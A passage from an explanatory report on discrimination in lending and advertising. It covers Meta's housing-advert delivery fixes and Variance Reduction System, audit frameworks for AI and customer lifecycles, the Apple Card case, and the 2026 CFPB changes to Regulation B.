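Competition matters because it determines whether a firm can absorb the loss. Suppose a card account costs a bank $150 a year to run and brings in $100 of interest and $50 of fees, so the bank makes no profit. If a law cuts the fees to $20, the bank has to raise interest by $30 or close the account. If the account instead brings in $140 of interest, the bank can accept a profit of $10 instead of $40. It may have little reason to raise interest, because customers who ignore late fees when they choose a card still compare interest rates and might leave. Agarwal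 and colleagues show that a fee limit can lower the total cost of borrowing only if the market is imperfectly competitive and customers overlook some of the fees.

UK insurance partly fits this reasoning. Insurers had been using profits from loyal customers to fund discounts for new ones, so the discounts shrank when the ban cut those profits. But the level of competition in a market doesn't by itself show whether a rule will work. Chan and colleagues suggest that the ban had no measurable effect on home insurance prices because a few large firms dominate that market and were under less pressure to pass savings on to customers.

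The discretion that remains after a fix is easier to see. An employer who may not ask about a criminal record can still guess an applicant's race from their name, and a bank with capped overdraft fees can still turn customers away. The CARD Act left banks fewer ways to make up the lost revenue because it restricted interest rate increases as well as fees. But a rule can't always block every alternative, and it also has to be enforced. Employers who kept the banned question on their forms didn't need a substitute for it.

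A firm is also more likely to shift the harm onto people who will not notice or cannot object. A job applicant who gets no callback does not know why, and a household that never opens an account does not complain to the bank. Cardholders facing a higher interest rate, by contrast, would see it on their statements.

None of these studies varied competition, discretion and the visibility of the cost separately, so the explanation is an inference from four cases that differ in many other ways. It is most useful for deciding where to look after a fix.

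### How far the cases apply to AI systems

All four cases concern rules on people and prices, and none of the researchers tested a change to an AI system. A lender cannot use their estimates to predict how much harm would move if it replaced a scoring model. The evidence is still relevant because firms usually put a model into a process run by people with the same sort of aims, and the same freedom at other steps, as the people in these cases.

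Removing an input from a model is like removing the question about criminal records from a job form. Suppose an employer that used to reject people with records trains screening software on its past hiring decisions, but deletes that field. The software can still learn to mark applicants down for anything that goes along with having a record, such as a gap in employment or a particular postcode, without anyone intending to discriminate. The developer can test for this by running the old and new versions on the same past applications and comparing whom they reject. Agan and Starr had to send thousands of fictitious applications to make the same comparison for human recruiters.

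A test of lending software covers only the step the software performs, so it cannot predict how the credit department, the call centre or the customers will react. A lender that adopts a less discriminatory underwriting model might approve more people in group B, and its pricing staff might then give them lower credit limits or higher rates. That could be a reasonable response to risk, or it could undo much of the gain. To find out, the lender would have to compare limits, rates and fees for similar borrowers before and after the change, and keep the old model running for some applicants as a comparison group.

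The UK insurance case is the closest of the four to automated decision-making, because insurers set prices with complex statistical techniques. Most of the breaches FCA supervisors found came from technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. A firm can therefore adopt a fair pricing rule in good faith and still overcharge people because its software is faulty. Facebook's changes to its advert system are a more direct test, because software chose who saw the adverts both before and after each fix.

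## Facebook housing adverts: three rounds of fixes

A Facebook advert goes through two steps before anyone sees it. In targeting, the advertiser picks an audience, such as adults who live near a new block of flats. In delivery, Facebook's software selects which members of that audience see it. Between 2019 and 2023 the company, now called Meta, fixed this system for US housing adverts three times. It removed targeting options, rebuilt a tool that finds audiences for advertisers, and then added software to correct delivery.

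### Limits on targeting

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others later sued, and Facebook settled in March 2019. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), from a separate case, lists what changed. From December 2019, housing advertisers could no longer use any option that described a protected trait, such as race, religion, sex or disability, or that seemed associated with one. Facebook also put all active housing adverts in a searchable public library.

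Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people, such as a landlord's current tenants, and finds other users who resemble them. For housing adverts, Facebook also replaced this tool with a modified version called Special Ad Audiences.

An auditor who checked the targeting menu in 2020 would have found the offending options gone, but the menu controlled only who could see an advert.

### Skewed delivery under neutral targeting

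Whenever a space for an advert opens on someone's screen, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Facebook's software chooses the bid for each person.

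Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click on an advert with a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival advert has a total value of 0.22. Facebook predicts that a certain person in group A has a 4% chance of clicking on the landlord's advert, so its total value is 5 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25 and it wins. For a person in group B, the predicted chance is 3%, so the total is 0.20 and the rival wins. The landlord targeted both people and will never learn that one of them did not see the advert.

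*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens on the real platform. The researchers ran pairs of adverts aimed at the same audience, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them. Facebook reports the sex and region of the people who see an advert but not their race, so the researchers built audiences with Black people from some regions and white people from others, and inferred race from region. They repeated the tests with the regions swapped.

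An advert's content and budget both skewed delivery, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. Facebook predicts that different groups will find different adverts relevant, so content affects who sees an advert. Budget matters because advertisers compete for views. A landlord with little to spend, like the recruiter in Dwork and Ilvento's example, could lose one group's views to a firm that bids more for them.

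Special Ad Audiences had a similar problem. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave Facebook's tools lists of people whose race they knew. From a list of 10,000 Black people, the old Lookalike tool built an audience that included about 61% of a list of 900,000 Black people but only 16% of a similar list of white people. The skew with Special Ad Audiences was only slightly smaller. The researchers could check only the people in each audience who lived in North Carolina, so they called the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

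### The 2022 agreement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery in August 2018. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case.

Meta agreed to withdraw Special Ad Audiences from housing adverts and to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts delivery so that the people who see an advert resemble the people eligible to see it. If Meta had kept Special Ad Audiences, the system would have measured delivery against a skewed audience.

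"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. The system first works out each group's eligible share, which is the group's share of all the adverts that people in the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Someone who sees twice as many adverts therefore counts twice. It then works out each group's delivered share, meaning its share of the views of this one advert. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

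variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the views and women 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible shares, a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and for race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, using four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

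### How the system changes bids

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, describes how the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number above or below 1 before the auction. In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.2 for the person in group B raises the total from 0.20 to 0.23, which beats the rival's 0.22. A multiplier of 0.8 for the person in group A lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.21, so the advert loses.

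The system's inputs are a numerical summary of the user's behaviour on the platform and a record of which groups have so far seen too much or too little of the advert. They do not include the user's own race or sex. Meta trains the system by rewarding changes that bring more views to an under-served group, so it learns which patterns of behaviour tend to go with which group. The system updates the record only after a batch of views and adds random noise to the counts, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

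One controller handles sex and another handles race, and the system raises a bid only when both signal that it should. In the version that can also lower bids, the system lowers every bid it does not raise. Timmaraju and colleagues made the upward multiplier large enough to bring an advert to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one strong enough to push it to the bottom about 85% of the time. This design makes it easier to reduce an over-served group's views than to increase an under-served group's.

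In a two-week experiment on live adverts, the version that could raise and lower bids reduced the share of adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race, relative to adverts outside the system. A version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% and 30%. The reductions were larger in Meta's simulations (92% and 68% for the first version), which shows why testing on the live system matters.

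### The targets, and what they allow

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing adverts that had to stay below each level of variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

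| Variance | Target, adverts with at least 300 views | Achieved | Target, adverts with more than 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had calculated for each advert. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is little evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also noted that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone an estimated race, although it considered Meta's 50% cut-off reasonable.

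A variance of 10% allows large differences between groups. In the example with shares of 0.4 and 0.6, men see the advert at two-thirds the rate of women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, yet the advert passes. Even larger differences can pass when a group is small. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and Facebook shows the advert to none of them, the variance can be exactly 10%, which also passes. That advert would exceed the 5% level, but the target at that level allows about 40% of adverts to exceed it for race.

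Imana and colleagues also point out that the measure counts views and ignores how many people received them, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets count every advert equally, however many views it gets. Meta does not publish these data for housing adverts, so the researchers used nearly 33,000 political adverts to estimate how much this could matter. If a platform left out the largest 19% of them, as the 81% target for race would permit, 79% of all views would go uncorrected, compared with 19% if it left out the same share at random. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, and recommended that the reviewer check.

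The system also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If a landlord advertises only in an area where 90% of users are white, the system aims for an audience that is 90% white. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that advertisers need to reach people they can serve, and that Meta already restricts how housing advertisers may target. Still, the choice gives the measure the same denominator problem as an approval rate, because people outside the target area are missing from both shares.

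### An external test

Imana and colleagues ran the first test of the system that did not depend on Meta's data. They could not run a housing advert without the system, because advertisers must label housing adverts and the label switches the system on. Instead they took adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one copy of each as housing. Several of these adverts were likely to reach a skewed audience without the system.

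They drew audiences of 30,000 people each, balanced by race and sex, from North Carolina's voter file. The two copies of an advert went to separate audiences so that the copies would not compete in the same ad auctions, and each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. Six adverts, two traits and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 adverts already had a variance below 5%.

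The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the adverts that ran with the system. This favours the system, because its adverts will naturally be close to their own average. The result is more convincing because the estimate (42% Black, 58% white) nearly matched the mix of people on the lists whom Facebook could link to an account (43% and 57%). The change was also visible without any estimate, as Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair advert's views without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

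However, the system cut the number of unique people who saw an advert by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. A landlord who used to reach 1,000 people for $20 would now reach about 900.

Some of the balance came from levelling down, which means giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. Imana and colleagues looked for it in the hair advert, which without the system mainly reached Black women. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw the advert less often than before. In a fifth, one group lost many views and the other did not gain as many. This can happen in the landlord's auction, where lowering the bid for the person in group A gives that view to the rival and does nothing for the person in group B.

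The effect may differ for real housing adverts. The test covered small, one-day campaigns in one state, and the system needed a few hours to start working. Because the paired adverts went to different audiences, competition from other advertisers may also have differed. After publication, the researchers corrected an error in their figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.

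The system did much less for job and credit adverts, which Meta had included voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as employment or credit, 55% to 60% of its views still went to Black users, and the variance stayed above the 10% allowed for housing. This comparison used one advert on three audiences. If the result holds more widely, the system works well mainly where Meta had agreed to numerical targets.

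### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Balancing an advert's audience therefore doesn't have to reduce its reach.

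Equal budgets can reach unequal audiences. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 people in group A and $20 in group B, then $10 for each group reaches 1,000 people in A and only 500 in B. A landlord also could not easily use the method, because it means choosing audiences by race and sex, which the 2019 settlement was meant to stop. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. Meta's software already divides advertisers' budgets for other purposes. The number of separate campaigns would grow quickly as more traits were added. The researchers offer the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished solution.

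### Displaced harm or older harm

The skew in delivery existed before the first fix, so the fix cannot have caused it. HUD complained about delivery in 2018, and Ali and colleagues published their tests in April 2019, eight months before Facebook removed the targeting options. Researchers found the skew because they tested what happened after an advertiser had chosen an audience.

Special Ad Audiences also inherited most of its bias from the Lookalike tool and reduced it only slightly. Some displacement may still have happened if advertisers who lost the targeting menu turned to lists of existing customers, or to pictures that appeal to one group, since an advert's content affects who is shown it. Checking this would require comparing how advertisers used lists and pictures before and after December 2019, and Meta holds most of those records.

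The lost reach and higher costs are different, because Imana and colleagues compared the same adverts with and without the system. An older problem or a general rise in advertising prices cannot easily explain them. This displacement is limited, because the harm stayed within the marketing stage. Part of it moved from the group that had seen too few of the adverts to everyone who now misses them, and to advertisers, who pay more. A firm that pays 12% more for each person reached might also advertise less, which would reduce views further. None of these tests followed people beyond the advert, so it is unclear whether the more balanced audiences led to more balanced enquiries or tenancies.

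### Meta's account and the system in 2026

Meta presents the system as a success. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), the company's vice president of civil rights, described it as a way to distribute adverts more equitably while protecting users' privacy. Austin argued that Meta could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness means in advertising. The company extended the system to US employment and credit adverts in 2023 and announced its launch for housing and employment adverts in Canada. The targets Meta met and the drop in variance that outside researchers measured both support its account. But neither Austin's post nor the paper by Timmaraju and colleagues reports how the system affects the number of people who see an advert or what advertisers pay.

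Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the parties extended it, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report on it. Public reporting seems to have stopped earlier. In December 2025 the official case page listed five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024, although the four-monthly schedule implies at least three more were due by then. In August 2026 Meta still explained the system on its website, which suggests that it has not abandoned the system but does not show how well it now works.

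The older problem also remains in countries where Meta has not launched the system. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminated by sex when showing job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier paid to run real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and Facebook still showed them selectively by sex.

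## Frameworks that claim to cover the whole process

The tests of Meta's system stopped once someone had seen the advert. Regulators, standards bodies and academics have designed broader frameworks, and several describe their scope with terms such as "end-to-end" or "lifecycle", though these terms do not always refer to the lifecycle of the same thing.

### The customer lifecycle and the model lifecycle

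Most AI frameworks follow the model lifecycle rather than the customer lifecycle. The model lifecycle covers design, data, training, deployment, monitoring and retirement, while the customer lifecycle runs from the first advert a person sees to debt collection.

Suppose a card issuer uses one model to choose who gets a mailing, another to check identity documents and a third to score applicants. An auditor who examines each model separately would write three files, each covering a model from the choice of training data to its retirement. For the identity check, the auditor might find that the model rejects 10% of genuine applicants in group A and 20% in group B, and trace the gap to too few darker-skinned faces in the training photographs. But the file would not show how many of the rejected people gave up. Staff handle the issuer's dispute queue by hand, so none of the files would cover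 it.

An auditor who follows customers starts with 1,000 people from each group and counts how many remain at each stage. This would reveal the lost applicants and the unanswered disputes, but the auditor might never learn why the identity check fails. An audit that follows the model often finds the cause, so a firm needs both kinds. But a firm can complete every task in a model-lifecycle framework without looking at collections if its collectors use no model.

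### Frameworks that follow the customer

US bank supervisors use the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which they issued in their current form in 2009. An examiner first learns how the lender makes loans and looks for warning signs, such as underwriters with wide discretion. The examiner then picks a focal point to test, which combines a product, a market, a decision centre, a period and a protected trait. One example is home-improvement loans to Hispanic applicants at a lender's Denver office in 2025. The lender must hand over its policies, application records and loan files.

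The procedures extend beyond the lending decision. *Fair servicing in focus* (Woosley and Taylor, 2025) quotes a passage that forbids lenders to treat borrowers differently "in servicing a loan or invoking default remedies". However, the examiners' step-by-step methods cover underwriting, pricing, steering, redlining and marketing, with no separate method for servicing.

Woosley and Taylor, who both work for compliance firms, suggest adapting the lending tests to mortgage servicing. A servicer could compare how often it refuses each group loan modifications and how long each group waits for a decision. It could also check whether one group tends to get a short pause in payments while another gets a lower interest rate, and which borrowers lose their homes. Woosley and Taylor think the hardest step is often finding usable records, because servicing data have no common standard.

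Examiners can do all this without waiting for a complaint, and Black and colleagues see that power as the main difference between lending and other fields. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission almost always relies on a worker to complain first. A bank examiner can direct a lender to correct a weakness and pass an unresolved case to enforcement staff.

The UK's Consumer Duty covers more of the process. Since July 2023 the FCA has required the firms it regulates to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The outcomes fall into four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. For a loan, these cover its design, interest rate and adverts, and the treatment of borrowers who fall behind. The Duty applies whether a person, a model or a paper form caused the problem.

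Firms must monitor what happens to their customers, check whether some groups get worse results than others, and report to their board at least once a year. A firm that finds it has caused harm must put it right, sometimes by paying compensation, and the FCA can fine firms that fail to do so. Customers cannot sue under the Duty itself. The FCA sets no equivalent of the 0.80 warning line, so each firm chooses its own measures and decides what counts as a good outcome.

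Insurance regulators in the United States have tried to cover the lifecycles of both the AI system and the insurance product. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, and each use of AI, including product development, marketing, pricing, claims and fraud detection.

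A regulator who investigates an insurer can ask for this programme, along with test results and contracts with vendors. The bulletin creates no new offence, so any penalty comes from existing law, such as the rules on unfair discrimination and claims handling. The bulletin also covers only AI. An insurer that delays claims because it employs too few staff may break other rules, but its AI programme would not reveal the delay. The insurer also does not have to check whether the customers who paid more because of one system were those whose claims another system flagged as suspicious.

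### Frameworks that follow the model

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a method for a company to audit its own system before launch. The method is called SMACTR, after its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors first examine what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then map the people involved in building and using it, and collect documents such as descriptions of the training data. After testing the system, they write a plan for fixing the risks they found.

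One of the method's tools comes from aerospace engineering. The team lists every way a part could fail, estimates how likely and how serious each failure is, and deals with the worst combinations first. A lender could apply this to far more than a model. If the list included "customer does not notice the second form", the team might prevent a failure like the one that left tens of thousands of Apple Card disputes uninvestigated. But the team would have to define the system broadly enough to include the form. The paper's subtitle calls the method "end-to-end", which refers to a system's development, not a customer's experience. Companies use the method voluntarily, and managers can ignore the result.

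Pipeline-aware fairness means looking for the causes of a model's unfairness in its developers' choices. Suppose a model underestimates how reliably people in group B repay loans. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue for finding the cause before making the usual adjustments to the model's scores or training to improve a chosen fairness measure. The developer may have counted a payment one day late as a default, trained only on people approved in the past, or dropped applicants with missing data.

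This approach can explain a gap that an adverse impact ratio only detects, but it is a research programme, not an audit standard. Black, Naidu and colleagues found that even people with training in machine learning struggled to guess how a particular choice would affect a model. The approach also covers only the developer's pipeline, which starts with the decision to build a model and does not include how disputes are handled.

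The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It groups an organisation's work into four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility, "map" describes the system and the people it affects, "measure" tests it, and "manage" deals with the risks. NIST tells organisations to evaluate fairness and to give affected people a way to report problems and appeal. A lender could use such a channel to collect complaints about several stages of lending. However, the framework is voluntary and general, with no required measure, threshold or penalty.

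The EU AI Act imposes duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, including software that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks throughout its lifetime and keep collecting data on how it performs after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, must keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Before using credit-scoring software, a bank must also assess how the software could affect people's fundamental rights. For a large company, breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

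The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers specific uses, which leaves gaps between the stages of lending. It includes software that targets job adverts but not software that targets credit adverts. It also includes credit scoring, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud and omits collection calls. Monitoring of the scoring model would therefore leave out people whom fraud software wrongly rejects. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no lender's practices have yet been tested under them.

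### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Stages covered | What it follows | Links outcomes across stages? | Who holds the data | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US examination procedures | Marketing to pricing in detail; servicing in principle | Applicants and borrowers | No; examiners test one focal point at a time | Lender, but examiners can demand it | Correction, enforcement or referral to the Justice Department |
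| UK Consumer Duty | Product design to collections | Customers, by product and group | Not required, though the board's report covers all stages | Each firm for its own part | Repair and compensation; FCA fines |
| US insurance bulletin | Product design to claims, where the insurer uses AI | AI systems and the decisions they support | No | Insurer and its vendors | Investigation; penalties under existing insurance law |
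| SMACTR | Whatever the company puts in scope | One system before launch | No | Developer | Redesign or cancellation, if managers agree |
| Pipeline-aware fairness | Usually one decision | One model | No; it links errors to design choices | Developer | A change to the model |
| NIST framework | Any stage that uses AI | AI systems | No | Whoever adopts it | Nothing in law |
| EU AI Act | Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | One high-risk system | No | Provider; deployers keep logs | Correction, withdrawal or fines |

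No framework in the table requires a firm to follow the same people from first contact to final outcome. An examiner could test marketing one year and servicing the next, and find a ratio of 0.90 each time without multiplying the two. US mortgage lenders recently gained a way to link the stages. According to Woosley and Taylor, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require servicers to keep each borrower's race, ethnicity, age, sex and preferred language for loans made since March 2023, and to pass the data on when a loan moves to another servicer. These records don't include people who never applied.

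### The Apple Card as a test

One rough way to compare the frameworks is to ask which of them would have led someone to the failures found in the Apple Card case. The comparison is hypothetical because most of the frameworks did not exist in 2019 and the card was not sold in Britain or the EU.

The most serious failures were in handling disputes. The Consumer Duty would have directed attention to them, because it covers customer support as well as the credit decision. A bank monitoring that support would sensibly have counted late replies. The US fair-lending procedures also extend to servicing, but an examiner using them would compare groups, and so could pass a bank that answered everyone equally late. An AI framework would normally have overlooked the failures, because the deadlines Goldman missed and the form Apple added did not depend on a credit model.

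A similar split appears in the finding on interest-free instalments. The Consumer Duty requires a firm to consider whether its customers understand what they are buying, and a trial with a few dozen shoppers might have shown that many thought the plan was automatic. US examiners check marketing for signs that a lender excludes or discourages a protected group, but other rules cover an advert that misleads everybody equally.

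AI frameworks better address the complaint that started the case, which was that a customer service agent could not explain a credit limit. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, and an auditor using SMACTR or the NIST framework could have identified the agents as people who needed to understand the model. A firm following the NIST framework might also have set up an appeals process before launch. Pipeline-aware fairness would have helped explain any gap in the credit limits themselves, but the New York investigators found no unlawful gap. The insurance bulletin does not apply to credit cards.

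Even the Consumer Duty might not have stopped the failures. It relies on a firm's board to act on what it learns, and Goldman's board went ahead despite the warning about the disputes system. Responsibility was also divided between Goldman and Apple. Apple never forwarded some disputes, so Goldman could not have counted them in its own monitoring. A regulator using the Duty would have needed Apple's records too, and could have held Apple directly responsible only if Apple was a regulated firm. The CFPB relied on a legal deadline for answering each dispute and a log of when Goldman replied, which were more specific than any framework.

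### The 2026 change to US credit rules

The US framework has since narrowed. The CFPB rewrote three parts of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but the agency adopted it unchanged.

First, the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, which it had covered since 1977 as the "effects test", and now states that the Act does not include that test. A card issuer therefore no longer breaks the regulation merely by using a model that refuses more people in group B, even if an equally accurate model would refuse fewer. The issuer still breaks the regulation if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking input, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for race.

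The second concerns discouragement, the main protection for people who have not yet applied. The old commentary covered "acts or practices" that could put people off applying because of a protected trait. The new rule covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the lender knew or should have known that the message would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. Telling a retired person not to bother applying is still illegal. Choosing where to open branches or place adverts no longer counts as discouragement, and encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging everyone else.

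In the opening example of a lender whose adverts reached 40% of group A and 30% of group B, regulators could have argued under the old wording that the choice of audience discouraged group B. They would now have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, or use another law.

The third change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The CFPB expects this to reduce the number of programmes but thinks the overall effect will be small, since the programmes accounted for 0.8% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in 2023.

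#### The argument over disparate impact

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The agency reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under other discrimination laws partly because they contain phrases about the results of an action, such as "otherwise make available" in the Fair Housing Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase.

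Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has also recognised disparate impact under a section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks the phrase. The CFPB answers that this section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no such exemption. Opponents also point out that the credit law requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks this could refer to different degrees of intent.

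The legislative history supports the opponents' position. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act named *Griggs*, the Supreme Court case about the high school diploma, as a guide for applying it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, adds that Congress later amended the Act several times without removing the doctrine. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak to override the Act's text.

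The courts have not settled whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding. Black and colleagues describe the courts as consistent, which is right about the direction of the rulings but makes the law sound more settled than it is. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could still accept a claim that the new regulation rejects.

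The sides also disagree about what the doctrine does to lenders. The CFPB worries that lenders trying to avoid unequal results will take race into account when they design policies, and that this may be unconstitutional. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* gives the industry's view that removing the doctrine will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive lending programmes. Consumer groups told the agency that the doctrine matters most for AI models, because it is especially hard to prove that anyone intended a model's results.

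The CFPB's estimate of the effects depends on how lenders respond. The agency expects lenders to save money on testing and auditing models, and acknowledges that some consumers may be refused credit or pay more. It thinks the harm will be limited because other laws still apply. One consumer group objected that these claims conflict, since lenders that keep testing because of other laws will not save the money. The agency replied that the savings may not materialise, and that lenders may benefit from cheaper examinations either way. It had no data to estimate the size of either effect.

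#### The argument over discouragement

Supporters of the narrower rule say regulators had started treating ordinary business decisions as illegal messages. A credit union argued that its charter already limits where it can open branches, and that treating those choices as "statements" created a risk of lawsuits without protecting anyone. The CFPB was also concerned about lenders' freedom of speech, and gave comments supporting local police as an example of what they may say.

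Critics argue that a lender can now exclude people without saying anything to them. According to NCLC, creditors will be able to choose who sees their best products online and steer other people towards worse ones. One commenter connected the change to the denominator problem, which is that a mortgage lender's reports leave out people who never applied. This gives a lender that wants to discriminate a reason to discourage people before they apply.

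A federal appeals court ruled in the 2024 Townstone case that the old discouragement rule was consistent with the Act. That ruling allows such a rule but does not clearly require the CFPB to keep the old version. The agency accepts that the change may lead some people not to apply and that some lenders may leave certain groups out of their advertising. It has the stronger argument when it says a branch map is an odd kind of statement, but the change leaves fewer federal tools for checking the stage where lenders already have the least data.

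#### What still applies

Intentional discrimination remains illegal at every stage of lending, including servicing. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other housing loans under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling. But in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. The Community Reinvestment Act still requires banks to serve the credit needs of their communities.

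For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law now matters more. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's law can cover disparate impact. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (2025) adopted disparate-impact rules under the state's discrimination law. The original rules required a business to show that a policy with unequal effects was necessary for a legitimate purpose and that no equally effective alternative would be less discriminatory. A card issuer that lends nationwide may therefore have to test its model for customers in New Jersey even when no federal regulation requires it.

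In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the new rule as one of several moves to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined to add this to the regulation, saying that the guidance would be too detailed and that it could not advise on other laws.

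Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) urged the agency to keep the old regulation, sued in Washington, D.C. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the agency did not properly weigh the costs or answer the comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the second suit as widening a continuing legal battle.

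### Whether any framework reduces harm

Evidence that these frameworks reduce harm is thin. The US examination regime has the longest record, and Black and colleagues found through interviews that it changed what lenders do. One lawyer at a lender said the firm would not do the review without the legal risk. But the interviews cannot show how many more people got credit. One vendor said that firms let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse to accept a similar loss for fairness.

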